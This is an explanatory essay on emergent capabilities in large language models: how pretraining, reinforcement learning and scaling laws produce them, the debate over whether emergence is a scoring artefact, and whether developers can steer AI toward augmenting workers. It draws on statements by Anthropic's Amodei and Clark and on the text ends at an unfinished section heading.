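# Emergent capabilities in AI models and the limits they set on steering AI's economic effects

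## What does it mean that AI models are grown, and why would that limit steering?

Emergent capabilities are abilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its designers did not specify. The large models behind products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini learned from data how to draft contracts, write software and translate between languages, without engineers writing code for each task. Researchers also use the term more narrowly, for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, but the broad sense is the one that matters in arguments about jobs.

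Many people would like AI to help workers more than it replaces them. Augmentation means that a person does a task better or faster with AI's help, while automation means that AI does a task a person used to do. Steering means deliberately changing which AI companies develop, or how people use it, in order to change its economic effects. Some people who build AI models doubt that developers can do much steering. Roughly, they argue that nobody can direct a general technology toward particular uses if nobody chose its abilities. Whether they are right depends partly on how companies make models and who makes which decisions in the process.

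### From parameters to product

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for doing arithmetic with them. The recipe turns text into numbers, combines these with the parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is gibberish.

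In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model reads text and predicts each next word. The training program then gives it a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. A probability of 0.20 gives a penalty of about 1.61, and 0.25 gives about 1.39. The program works out which tiny change to each parameter would lower the penalty, makes the changes, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026) credits this stage with giving a model its general knowledge and capabilities. The penalty doesn't directly measure any of these capabilities, but training can still produce them. For example, a model can better predict a French sentence printed below its English original if it can translate, so training pushes it towards translating even though nobody specified that as a goal.

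Post-training covers everything after the main training run. Developers show the model examples of good answers, collect people's ratings of its replies, or set it tasks that software can grade. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers therefore choose which behaviour to reward. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is a long public document about the character that the company wants its Claude models to have, and on Posit's reading, answers that follow it count as successes in post-training. Post-training now also matters for what models can do, not just how they behave. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, reports that capability improvements increasingly come from refining models for specific tasks at this stage.

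The next stage is deployment, when people start to use the model. Until then, the developer has nearly all the control, because it chooses the data, the recipe for the model's arithmetic (the "architecture") and the training tasks. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*, counts such choices among the extensive tools that AI companies have for shaping capabilities and behaviour. In deployment, the developer shares control with the people and businesses that use the model. It still sets prices and terms, and it can run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that watches requests and answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less harm. But a business that buys access writes its own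 standing instructions, connects the model to its own files and software, and decides which of its employees' tasks to hand over, while the employees decide what to type. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the model is called "open-weight", and anyone can download it, run it and train it further.

### What the grower sets

The idea that AI models are grown comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, popularised it in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on why researchers should learn to understand how models work internally. He credits his co-founder Chris Olah, who pioneered this research, with the phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The essay contrasts generative models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, and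 a video game character speaks a line because somebody put it there. When a generative model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another.

Amodei explains the comparison in a footnote to the essay. A gardener sets the water, sunlight, trellis and species, which roughly determine where the plant will grow, but its exact shape is unpredictable. An AI developer likewise sets the architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm, and the mechanisms behind the model's thinking emerge from these. Amodei adds that people understand, and sometimes control, many systems in principle but not in detail, including economies and snowflakes.

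The essay's point is that developers don't know how a model does what it does. The footnote's mention of a trellis and a choice of species suggests that they still have some say over what it can do.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, makes the comparison more strongly. In his October 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, he called the technology "more akin to something grown than something made" (Clark, 2025). In his description, the developer sets up the right initial conditions and puts a scaffold in the ground, and something grows that is too complex for anyone to have designed. He extends this picture to what the systems can do, describing a decade of watching more computing power bring new capabilities, and says that each larger system tests as much more capable at economically useful things. A separate literature examines how well the record supports this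 picture of emergence, but the steering argument depends on the conclusion people draw from it.

### Clark's claim and the replies

Clark had drawn a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier in a discussion with two labour-policy specialists and Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass. The think tank published the discussion on September 24, 2025, in *For Whom the Machine Toils*, a collection on technology and workers. Cass asked whether governments should ever use regulation to slow AI down and give the labour market time to adjust. Clark answered that the direction of AI's spread was as much of a difficulty as its speed, because AI was moving into every part of the economy at once.

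He told American Compass that companies have "a small amount of choice" about where they push the technology. His example was formal mathematics, where several companies were deliberately trying to make their systems better at proofs. But these efforts take place amid "a rising tide of generic capability improvement" that is broad and increasingly deep. He concluded that AI companies can't "steer" their systems into the economy, because the systems are platforms that users can adapt to an arbitrary range of tasks, rather than tools for particular niches.

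A company that can't steer AI's economic effects can still measure them, and Clark gave this as a large part of the reason for the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's published record of what people use Claude for, sorted by the US government's classification of occupations. He read the results so far as showing that AI spreads to wherever it is most valuable and its output is easiest to use. Code, for example, can run as soon as the model writes it, but someone still has to do the physical work that gardening advice calls for.

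Later in the same conversation, Clark softened his claim that companies can't steer. He said that if things moved very fast, the public might want to ask AI firms how far they could "tilt the mix between augmentation and automation", though he expected people who think advanced AI is close to doubt that this would work for long. Cass pressed him on whether firms should tilt it as far as they could. Clark replied that people at Anthropic had "gone back and forth" on how far, or how effectively, anyone could. He then said he hoped society would intentionally speed up adoption in industries with poor productivity and watch the fastest adopters closely. That is also steering, by industry, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim. Most likely, Clark's "can't" refers to what a developer can do by shaping the model, and leaves open what companies and governments together might do about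 its spread.

Chris Griswold, the policy director of American Compass, answered that nothing about the outcome is inevitable. He said AI companies, the firms that deploy the systems, workers and policymakers all share control over the balance between augmenting and replacing workers. Earlier in the discussion, he had argued that why firms adopt a technology matters more than how fast they do. A firm can use AI to produce more or to show Wall Street a smaller payroll, and its choice depends less on the technology than on its incentives and whether its workers have a voice.

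Matt Sigelman, who runs the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, was not sure that automation and augmentation are opposing forces. In his group's data, the jobs with the greatest automation effects also have the greatest augmentation effects. The effect on a given role depends on how AI is used, which employers control more than AI labs do.

Neither Griswold nor Sigelman disputed Clark's account of the technology. Griswold assigned the responsibility to more people. Sigelman agreed with Clark that the labs' control is limited, but for a reason unrelated to how models are made. Employers would have the same choice about a machine that engineers had designed in every detail.

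### Four premises

Clark made his point in a few sentences of conversation and never set it out in steps. To get from the way companies make models to the conclusion that a developer can do little to favour helping workers over replacing them, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Nobody specifies a model's capabilities. They form in training.
2. A developer cannot raise or lower a chosen capability by much.
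3. The same capability serves to assist a worker and to replace one.
4. Users decide which of the two happens.

If the third and fourth premises are true, the first two hardly matter, because even a developer with perfect control over every capability could not supply the kind that helps workers without the kind that replaces them, and the customer would choose between them. If the third is false, and some capabilities mainly help workers while others mainly replace them, the conclusion depends on the second, because a developer who could strengthen the first kind and limit the other could steer AI's economic effects. The first premise, that models are grown, matters only as a reason to believe the second.

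The fact that AI models are grown is a weak reason to expect limits on steering them. Over thousands of years, farmers in Mexico turned a wild grass with a few hard kernels into maize by keeping seed from the plants with bigger ears, without knowing what a gene was or how a kernel forms. Selecting for a trait requires a way to recognise it and many rounds of choosing, but no knowledge of the mechanism. Reinforcement learning works the same way, by selecting among graded attempts, and formal mathematics suits it well because software can check whether a proof is valid. Clark's own example of a "push" is therefore a case of someone selecting for a capability in a grown system.

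Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of January 2026 on the dangers of advanced AI, describes how developers fix their models' weaknesses. With each release, companies measure what the model does badly, and customers report more problems. The companies then collect tasks that show these weaknesses and train the next model on them. Users once thought the wrong number of fingers in AI-generated pictures of hands was an inherent weakness of the technology, and Amodei says that pretty much every weakness of this sort gets fixed, often within months. He is explaining why human workers can't count on AI's gaps to protect their jobs, so he has no motive here to exaggerate developers' power to steer. His account is still testimony that developers routinely and deliberately improve chosen capabilities.

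Breeding also suggests a better argument for the second premise. Traits can be linked, so that selecting for one unintentionally changes others. If capabilities are linked in this way, a developer could improve any one of them, but not by itself. Anthropic (2026), the research agenda of the institute that Clark leads, asserts something close to this. It says that AI systems tend to advance many capabilities at once, and that one that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking into computers. Clark made the same point about security in June 2026 on the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots*. In the edited version, The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, he contrasts AI with jet engines. A government can treat the engine in an airliner differently from the one in a missile, but a model's dangerous properties are "intertwined"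 with its valuable ones.

Yet according to the same agenda, markets steer model improvement toward private return, leaving fields such as drug discovery and materials science with less investment than they merit, which implies that improvement could have taken a different direction. Clark himself wants to reduce one capability. In an interview with Thompson (2026), *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, he likened AI to a factory that turns out cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and said that companies should work with government to "take that capability surface off" for nuclear weapons. He said most of the industry was going down that path, for biological weapons too. This doesn't prove that anyone can remove a capability cleanly, but the effort would be pointless if a strict version of the second premise were true. How tightly capabilities are bundled is a matter of degree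 that only experiments can settle.

The third and fourth premises depend even less on models being grown. Clark said companies can't steer because their systems are adaptable platforms, which is a different property from being grown. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go players, acquired its skill in training and can only play Go. Programmers wrote every function in a spreadsheet program, yet it works equally well for a firm that wants fewer bookkeepers and a firm that wants its bookkeepers to do more. The spreadsheet's maker has no more control over how firms use it than Anthropic has over how customers use its model. It arguably has less, since a company that runs its model on its own computers can see some of what customers do with it and can change the terms.

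### The bus and the dials

Amodei opens his April 2025 essay by saying that AI can be steered, although the forces driving it are too powerful to stop. People can change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose and the details of how AI reaches society. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he writes. He evidently saw no conflict between this and comparing AI development to growing a plant a few paragraphs later. Two of his three items, the applications and the details of the rollout, lie outside training, so steering them doesn't require understanding how the model works.

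By January 2026 Amodei had applied the idea to jobs, though with less confidence. He argued that AI is becoming "a general labor substitute for humans", which is about as strong a statement of the third premise as anyone in the industry has made. He still saw a choice in how AI companies work with business customers. A customer can do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same number, and he wrote that there "may be some room" to steer customers towards the second option. Fortune (2026) highlighted the passage in its report on the essay. By Amodei's own account the room is small. He expects the market to produce both results eventually, says a competitive company has to serve both, and hopes at most to gain some time.

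Clark's emphasis moved in the other direction. When Thompson asked him in March 2026 about Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, he said he did not agree with it, because the outcome "is a choice that we can make". He went on to describe public choices, such as creating jobs in teaching and nursing and subsidising their wages. In May his institute asked in its agenda whether AI companies, acting as an industry and with government, might have "dials" to control the spread of AI sector by sector, as a central bank has interest rates, and whether turning them would benefit the public. In June, on *Odd Lots*, he imagined measuring where AI speeds up a science most and then redirecting computing power to that field. These ideas are consistent with what he said in September 2025 about aiming a model, since they all act on where a finished model goes or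 on what the state does about the results. In July Anthropic announced a $200 million fund for outside research on AI's economic effects. The first priority in its *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) is shaping AI's impact on workers "at the firm and workplace level", which is where Sigelman had said the decisions get made.

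## How do capabilities appear that nobody specified?

A capability is something a model can do when people prompt and equip it well, even if it rarely does so otherwise. Arithmetic, translation and programming can form during pretraining because each helps the model predict the next word, which lowers its penalty for wrong predictions.

### Why guessing the next word rewards arithmetic

Suppose the training text includes the line "347 + 285 = 632", and the model predicts the answer digit by digit. A model that has learned only that digits follow an equals sign can do little better than give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.10. Its penalty is about 2.30 per digit, or 6.9 for the whole answer. A model that can add gives the right digits a probability close to 1, so its penalty is almost zero.

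Memorising the line would also remove the penalty, but only for that line. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and many of them appear rarely even in a huge body of text. Parameters that carry out addition lower the penalty on all these sums. Over many different sums, the small changes that build a general method reinforce each other, unlike changes that each store one answer.

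Code works the same way. A program may use a name defined two hundred lines earlier, and a model that keeps track of definitions will predict that name better. If the program's output appears below the code, the surest way to predict it is to work through the program. People write down the results of many kinds of work, and a model often can't predict those results well without doing some of the work.

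Researchers have traced a few simple abilities to specific changes inside a model. Most language models contain components called attention heads, which set how much each prediction draws on each earlier word. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models whose developers had saved copies throughout training. In one test, a sequence ran from 1 to 9, started again and stopped at 8, and the model had to supply the 9. For much of training, the model gave the right answer a very low probability. Then, between one saved copy and the next, the probability rose sharply. At the same point, heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the previous item and the matching place earlier in the sequence.

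The researchers then copied the later attention patterns into the earlier saved copy, which gained most of the ability. The task needed both kinds of head, and one kind was of little use without the other, which probably helps explain why the ability appeared all at once. Drafting a contract presumably depends on many such mechanisms, and the experiment doesn't show how they combine.

### Smooth totals and sudden abilities

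The average penalty over a broad sample of text, which researchers call the loss, falls very regularly as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for it. With *p* for the number of parameters and *d* for the amount of data, it is

loss = *E* + *A*/*p*ᵃ + *B*/*d*ᵇ

where researchers fit the other values to past training runs. *E* is the part that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink steadily as the developer adds parameters and data. A relationship of this kind is called a scaling law.

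A single ability can appear suddenly without visibly changing this curve, because it accounts for so little of the total. Suppose one word or digit in 100,000 is part of the answer to an addition problem. A model that learns to add perfectly cuts its penalty on those answers from 2.30 to almost zero, but its average penalty falls by only 0.000023, too little to see on a graph. Thousands of these drops at different times combine into what looks like a smooth slope.

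Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues gave this explanation in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), where they called any specific task a "tiny slice" of what a model predicts. They compared this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. The paper came from Anthropic, and Clark was its corresponding author and Amodei a co-author, so it is an early version of the account of emergence that Clark used in 2025.

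The best-known example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing would give 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

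Ganguli and his co-authors also pointed out that developers may not know what a finished model can do until somebody happens to ask it. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. They argued that the smooth loss curve makes large models a safer investment and so speeds up their development, while unexpected capabilities make the consequences hard to foresee. They still thought people could influence the outcome, and listed interventions to make these models more beneficial.

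Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergence more narrowly, as abilities that only larger models have. Most later work uses or disputes this definition. Performance stays close to chance until models reach a critical scale, then rises well above chance. The paper lists dozens of cases, including answering questions in Persian, unscrambling the letters of a word, and solving word problems by writing out the steps.

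Experts can misjudge what more scale will do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without a major redesign.

The critical scale also depended on how developers trained the model. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two older models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not. They couldn't isolate the cause but suggested that one possible cause was better training data, with more code and more languages. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to work only with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon did it with 11 billion.

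### What the scoring rule does

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model has to get every digit of a sum right to earn a point, steady progress on single digits can look like no progress and then a sudden leap.

If a model has a chance *p* of getting each step of a ten-step task right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is *p*¹⁰.

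| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, a model that gets half its steps right will score zero about nine times in ten. A researcher who saw only the final scores would conclude that the model couldn't do any of them.

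Schaeffer and his colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, the jumps became gradual improvement. When they kept marking whole answers right or wrong but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option above all the others. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in simple image-processing networks by counting an image as correct only if its error fell below a cutoff.

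Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage existed only "because of the programmers' choice of metric". The 2023 paper claims only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it doesn't rule out real ones. Wei and colleagues had already seen in 2022 that the loss on some of these tasks improved before the scores did, but they argued that this didn't explain the jumps on classification tasks or show at what scale a jump would come. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the 2023 paper had not fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

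Economically, whether the jump is in the model or in the score matters less than whether the score measures something people pay for. All-or-nothing scoring often does, because a payroll run with one wrong step in ten is still wrong, and a program with one broken line may not start. Partial credit is a better guide when a person checks the work, since a draft with one mistake can still save time if the mistake is easy to find.

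The same steady improvement can look gradual to a firm that uses AI to assist its staff and sudden to a firm that wants to leave AI unattended. As *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the number of mistakes a checker must fix falls from two per task to one every two tasks, while the share of tasks that need no correction rises from 11% to 60%. A firm that requires nine tasks in ten to come out right without a check can't leave the model unattended until *p* reaches about 0.99. The real figures will differ, because mistakes tend to cluster and a model can sometimes catch its own.

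### How well researchers can forecast

Finer scoring may not make capabilities as predictable as Schaeffer's 2023 paper seemed to suggest. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced multiple-choice scores back to the probabilities behind them. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20 but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.30, it now gets the question wrong even though it has improved on the right answer. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change too.

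In one set of science questions, the model's raw score for the right answer closely tracked the amount of computation used in training for about 90% of them. Comparing the right answer with the alternatives reduced that share to only 40%. Using a continuous score didn't restore the relationship, even though the same kind of score had smoothed away jumps in the earlier paper.

Other researchers tried forecasting capabilities from a model's loss instead of its size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some abilities rise above guessing only when the loss drops below a threshold, whatever the model's size and even under continuous scoring. It redefines an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a related finding from 2025 that models with the same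 loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or design, provided they learned from the same data. That condition matters for steering because it leaves the choice of data as a way to change which capabilities a model has at a given loss.

A model's loss doesn't always predict its performance on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment could change the pattern. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

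Apple researchers had more success later that year. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted a simple curve relating computation directly to scores on twelve popular tests. Their forecasts for runs with up to 6.7 times more computation were off by two percentage points on average, and by more than five on school mathematics problems. This fits with the 39%, since they used a consistent recipe and well-established tests, and fitted the curve only to models that already scored at least five points above guessing. That last restriction excludes the hard case, in which small models show no sign of the ability.

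In November 2026, a Stanford group published a way to predict how large models will do on problems that small models fail (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Hinted Scaling Laws*). They gave models part of the solution to each problem, such as the first third of a worked answer or the whole answer with half its words blanked out, and measured how scores rose as the hints grew. With enough help, a small model that fails every problem unaided will solve some of them. In their data, more help had much the same effect as a larger model, so they could fit one curve to both and use it to estimate how a large model would do with no help.

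One test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast the school mathematics score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. The large model scored 25.9%. The forecast came within three points of that, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

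This is strong evidence that people have called abilities unpredictable only because they measured them too coarsely. But the researchers tested the method on models that already existed, and it requires problems with known solutions, so they can't use it to give hints for an ability nobody has thought to test.

Chance sets another limit. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. When tested on longer numbers than any in training, the models at many sizes split into a group that did well and one that did badly. The share that did well rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they could see either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on luck.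 The split remained under continuous scoring, so the scoring rule can't fully explain sudden breakthroughs.

The developer's choices of training data and model size changed the odds. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of a small language model 80 times and retrained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most versions couldn't answer in the right format, and with 10%, some still couldn't. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above the level of guessing. A model three times as large reached that level reliably with only 10%. Baherwani and colleagues saw a similar effect of size on the repetition test, which all of their larger models learned but some of their smallest never did. Chance therefore probably matters less for abilities a large model can easily learn than for those it can barely learn.

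Forecasters can also extrapolate from the trend across released models rather than from individual training runs. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that the leading models of 2025 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person roughly one to two and a half hours, and that the length of such tasks doubled about every six months. The table's arithmetic suggests why task length can grow so fast. A model that gets 90% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing about seven steps without a mistake, while one that gets 99% right has an even chance of finishing about 69.

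*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale and projects that over three years the best models will improve by twice as much as they did between GPT-4o and GPT-5. It warns that slower growth in computing power could make the projection wrong. It also notes that the trend may already have changed once, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If reasoning models did change the trend, the change came from developers adopting a new training method.

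### Not specified, not predicted, not predictable

Discussions of emergence often conflate three claims about an ability. The first is that nobody specified it, meaning that no engineer wrote it or set a training task for it. The second is that nobody predicted it at the time. The third is that it is unpredictable, which is a much stronger claim because it means that no available method could have forecast it.

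A capability that nobody specified can still be predictable. Wei and colleagues conflated the two ideas when they called emergent tasks unpredictable "in the sense that" pretraining didn't explicitly include them. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. A developer can also aim for a capability without knowing when it will arrive, as did the companies that Clark described pushing their models towards formal mathematics.

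Nobody specifies most of the abilities that form in pretraining, and research since 2022 gives no reason to doubt this. Some were predicted and others were not, depending partly on whether anyone tried. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, refers to their "inherent unpredictability", but the Stanford results make that hard to defend for abilities that somebody can already test. The claim remains plausible for abilities that nobody is looking for, which is one reason a model's skill at breaking into computers can surprise even its developer.

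Developers can greatly improve a capability without specifying how it works. Zhao and colleagues didn't write the mechanism for answering exam questions into their models, yet they turned frequent failure into reliable success by adding more exam questions. The argument that developers can't steer AI's economic effects depends on two claims: that nobody specified the capabilities, and that developers can't raise or lower a chosen capability by much. The second doesn't follow from the first.

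If capabilities were unpredictable, the argument would be somewhat stronger. A developer that couldn't foresee what a training run would produce couldn't aim it in advance. It could still test the finished model and correct the next one, which is how Amodei says companies deal with their models' weaknesses. Unpredictability does more harm to planning, such as a government's plan to retrain workers before their tasks disappear. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues note that economists and governments want forecasts of capabilities because it is so hard to work out effects on labour from a model's loss. Forecasts of test scores get them closer, but they still can't tell which tasks employers will hand over to AI.

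Even accurate forecasts wouldn't give developers control. A company might know almost exactly how much better its next model will be at bookkeeping and still be unable to limit that skill without weakening the arithmetic and careful reading that its other customers pay for. A scaling curve for a single task doesn't show how that skill is linked to others.

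## Can developers strengthen one capability without strengthening the rest?

A model that does well on one test usually does well on most others. This may be because its abilities share a common cause, in which case a developer can only raise them together, or because companies are working on all of them at once. Test scores show only how closely capabilities rise together, so finding out whether a developer can strengthen one without the others takes experiments with training.

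### One large factor and a little "Claudiness"

Researchers summarise models' test scores with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to the next, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the tests were unrelated, every component would capture a similar small share of the variation. When the first component instead captures most of it and gives every test a positive weight, a model's score on that component is enough to predict roughly how it will do on any of the tests.

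In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to 77 open pretrained models' scores on common tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three together about 97%. One of the smaller components mostly reflected programming, which is unsurprising because the sample included models such as StarCoder, whose developers had trained them specifically on code.

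Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late 2025 analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, covers newer models and harder tests. The first component captured about half the variation in scores. The second barely stood out from what random numbers would produce, but models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and working through long tasks, and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thought Anthropic had probably produced this pattern on purpose, by concentrating on models that write software with little supervision. Without extra investment, these models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

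Larger collections of scores show a similar pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, assembled public results for 84 models on 133 tests. In subsets with no missing scores, two components captured more than 90% of the variation, though most of these subsets covered few models. Results on five well-chosen tests predicted a model's other scores with a typical error of about four points. The second component reflected differences between kinds of work rather than overall strength, with coding and long documents on one side and web research and competition mathematics on the other. Four of the five models with the highest scores on this component were versions of Claude.

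Tests of paid work fit the pattern too. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard of twelve tests, four of which imitate professional work or the use of software tools. Among 96 model configurations with a full set of scores, the first component captured 79.4% of the variation, and the four work tests did not form a separate group. A model's average on the other eleven tests explained about 77% of the variation in its score on a given work test, and using three factors instead of that average raised this to 81%. The tests therefore measure more than one thing, but a company that improves its model in general can expect it to get better at paid work.

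### What a correlation leaves open

The size of the first component mostly restates how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, and each test counts equally, then

share of the first component = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

Zhu's twelve tests have an average correlation of 0.79. For that average, the formula gives 81%, close to the actual 79.4%. The percentage does almost nothing to explain why the test scores are correlated.

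Test scores rise and fall together partly because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. A sample that runs from 2019 to 2025 will therefore show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the leading factor's share of what the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the drop could be due to chance.

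Companies' choices probably also help explain why capabilities rise together. Companies train on overlapping collections of internet text and, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out, tune their models against well-known tests. But a correlation across models doesn't show whether a developer could strengthen one capability alone. Similarly, a survey of a thousand supermarkets would find that those with more kinds of cheese tend to have more kinds of batteries, because both depend on the size of the store. It wouldn't show whether a manager could order more cheese without ordering more batteries.

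Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve broadly because customers want many abilities and developers pay for all of them. Epoch AI counted Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

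If the correlations depend on what companies choose to work on, they should weaken when companies start working on different things. Krakauer reports something like this on four common tests. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies mostly improved their models by making them larger, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, after reasoning models arrived. However, the later group has only four models, far too few to rely on.

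Differences between models can also mislead. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes giving every model practice at a type of task before testing it. After this practice, two mathematics tests that had ranked the models differently produced much more similar rankings. So some apparent specialisation is only familiarity with a kind of question, which developers can supply fairly easily.

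### How automatically graded training works

Much of the experimental work concerns reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of checks. In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each one scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates, for each answer,

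advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

and adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

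The model therefore needs to get some answers right by chance early in training. If it gets a problem right 5% of the time, about 34% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one right answer, which is plenty to learn from. But if it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group in a thousand will.

Such training may create new capabilities or only elicit ones the model already had. Researchers usually investigate this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it within *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

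Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves problems A and B 5% of the time each. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Tries allowed | Base model, average over A and B | Tuned model, average over A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

With one try, the tuned model does nine times as well as the base model. With 14 or more tries, the base model does better because it eventually finds both answers, while the tuned model can no longer produce B.

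A customer who gets one answer and can't quickly check it wants the tuned model. A mathematician with a proof checker may prefer the base model, because they can generate 64 answers, at 64 times the cost, and keep one that works. Most office work resembles the first case, since checking 64 draft contracts would take longer than writing one.

### Does it create anything?

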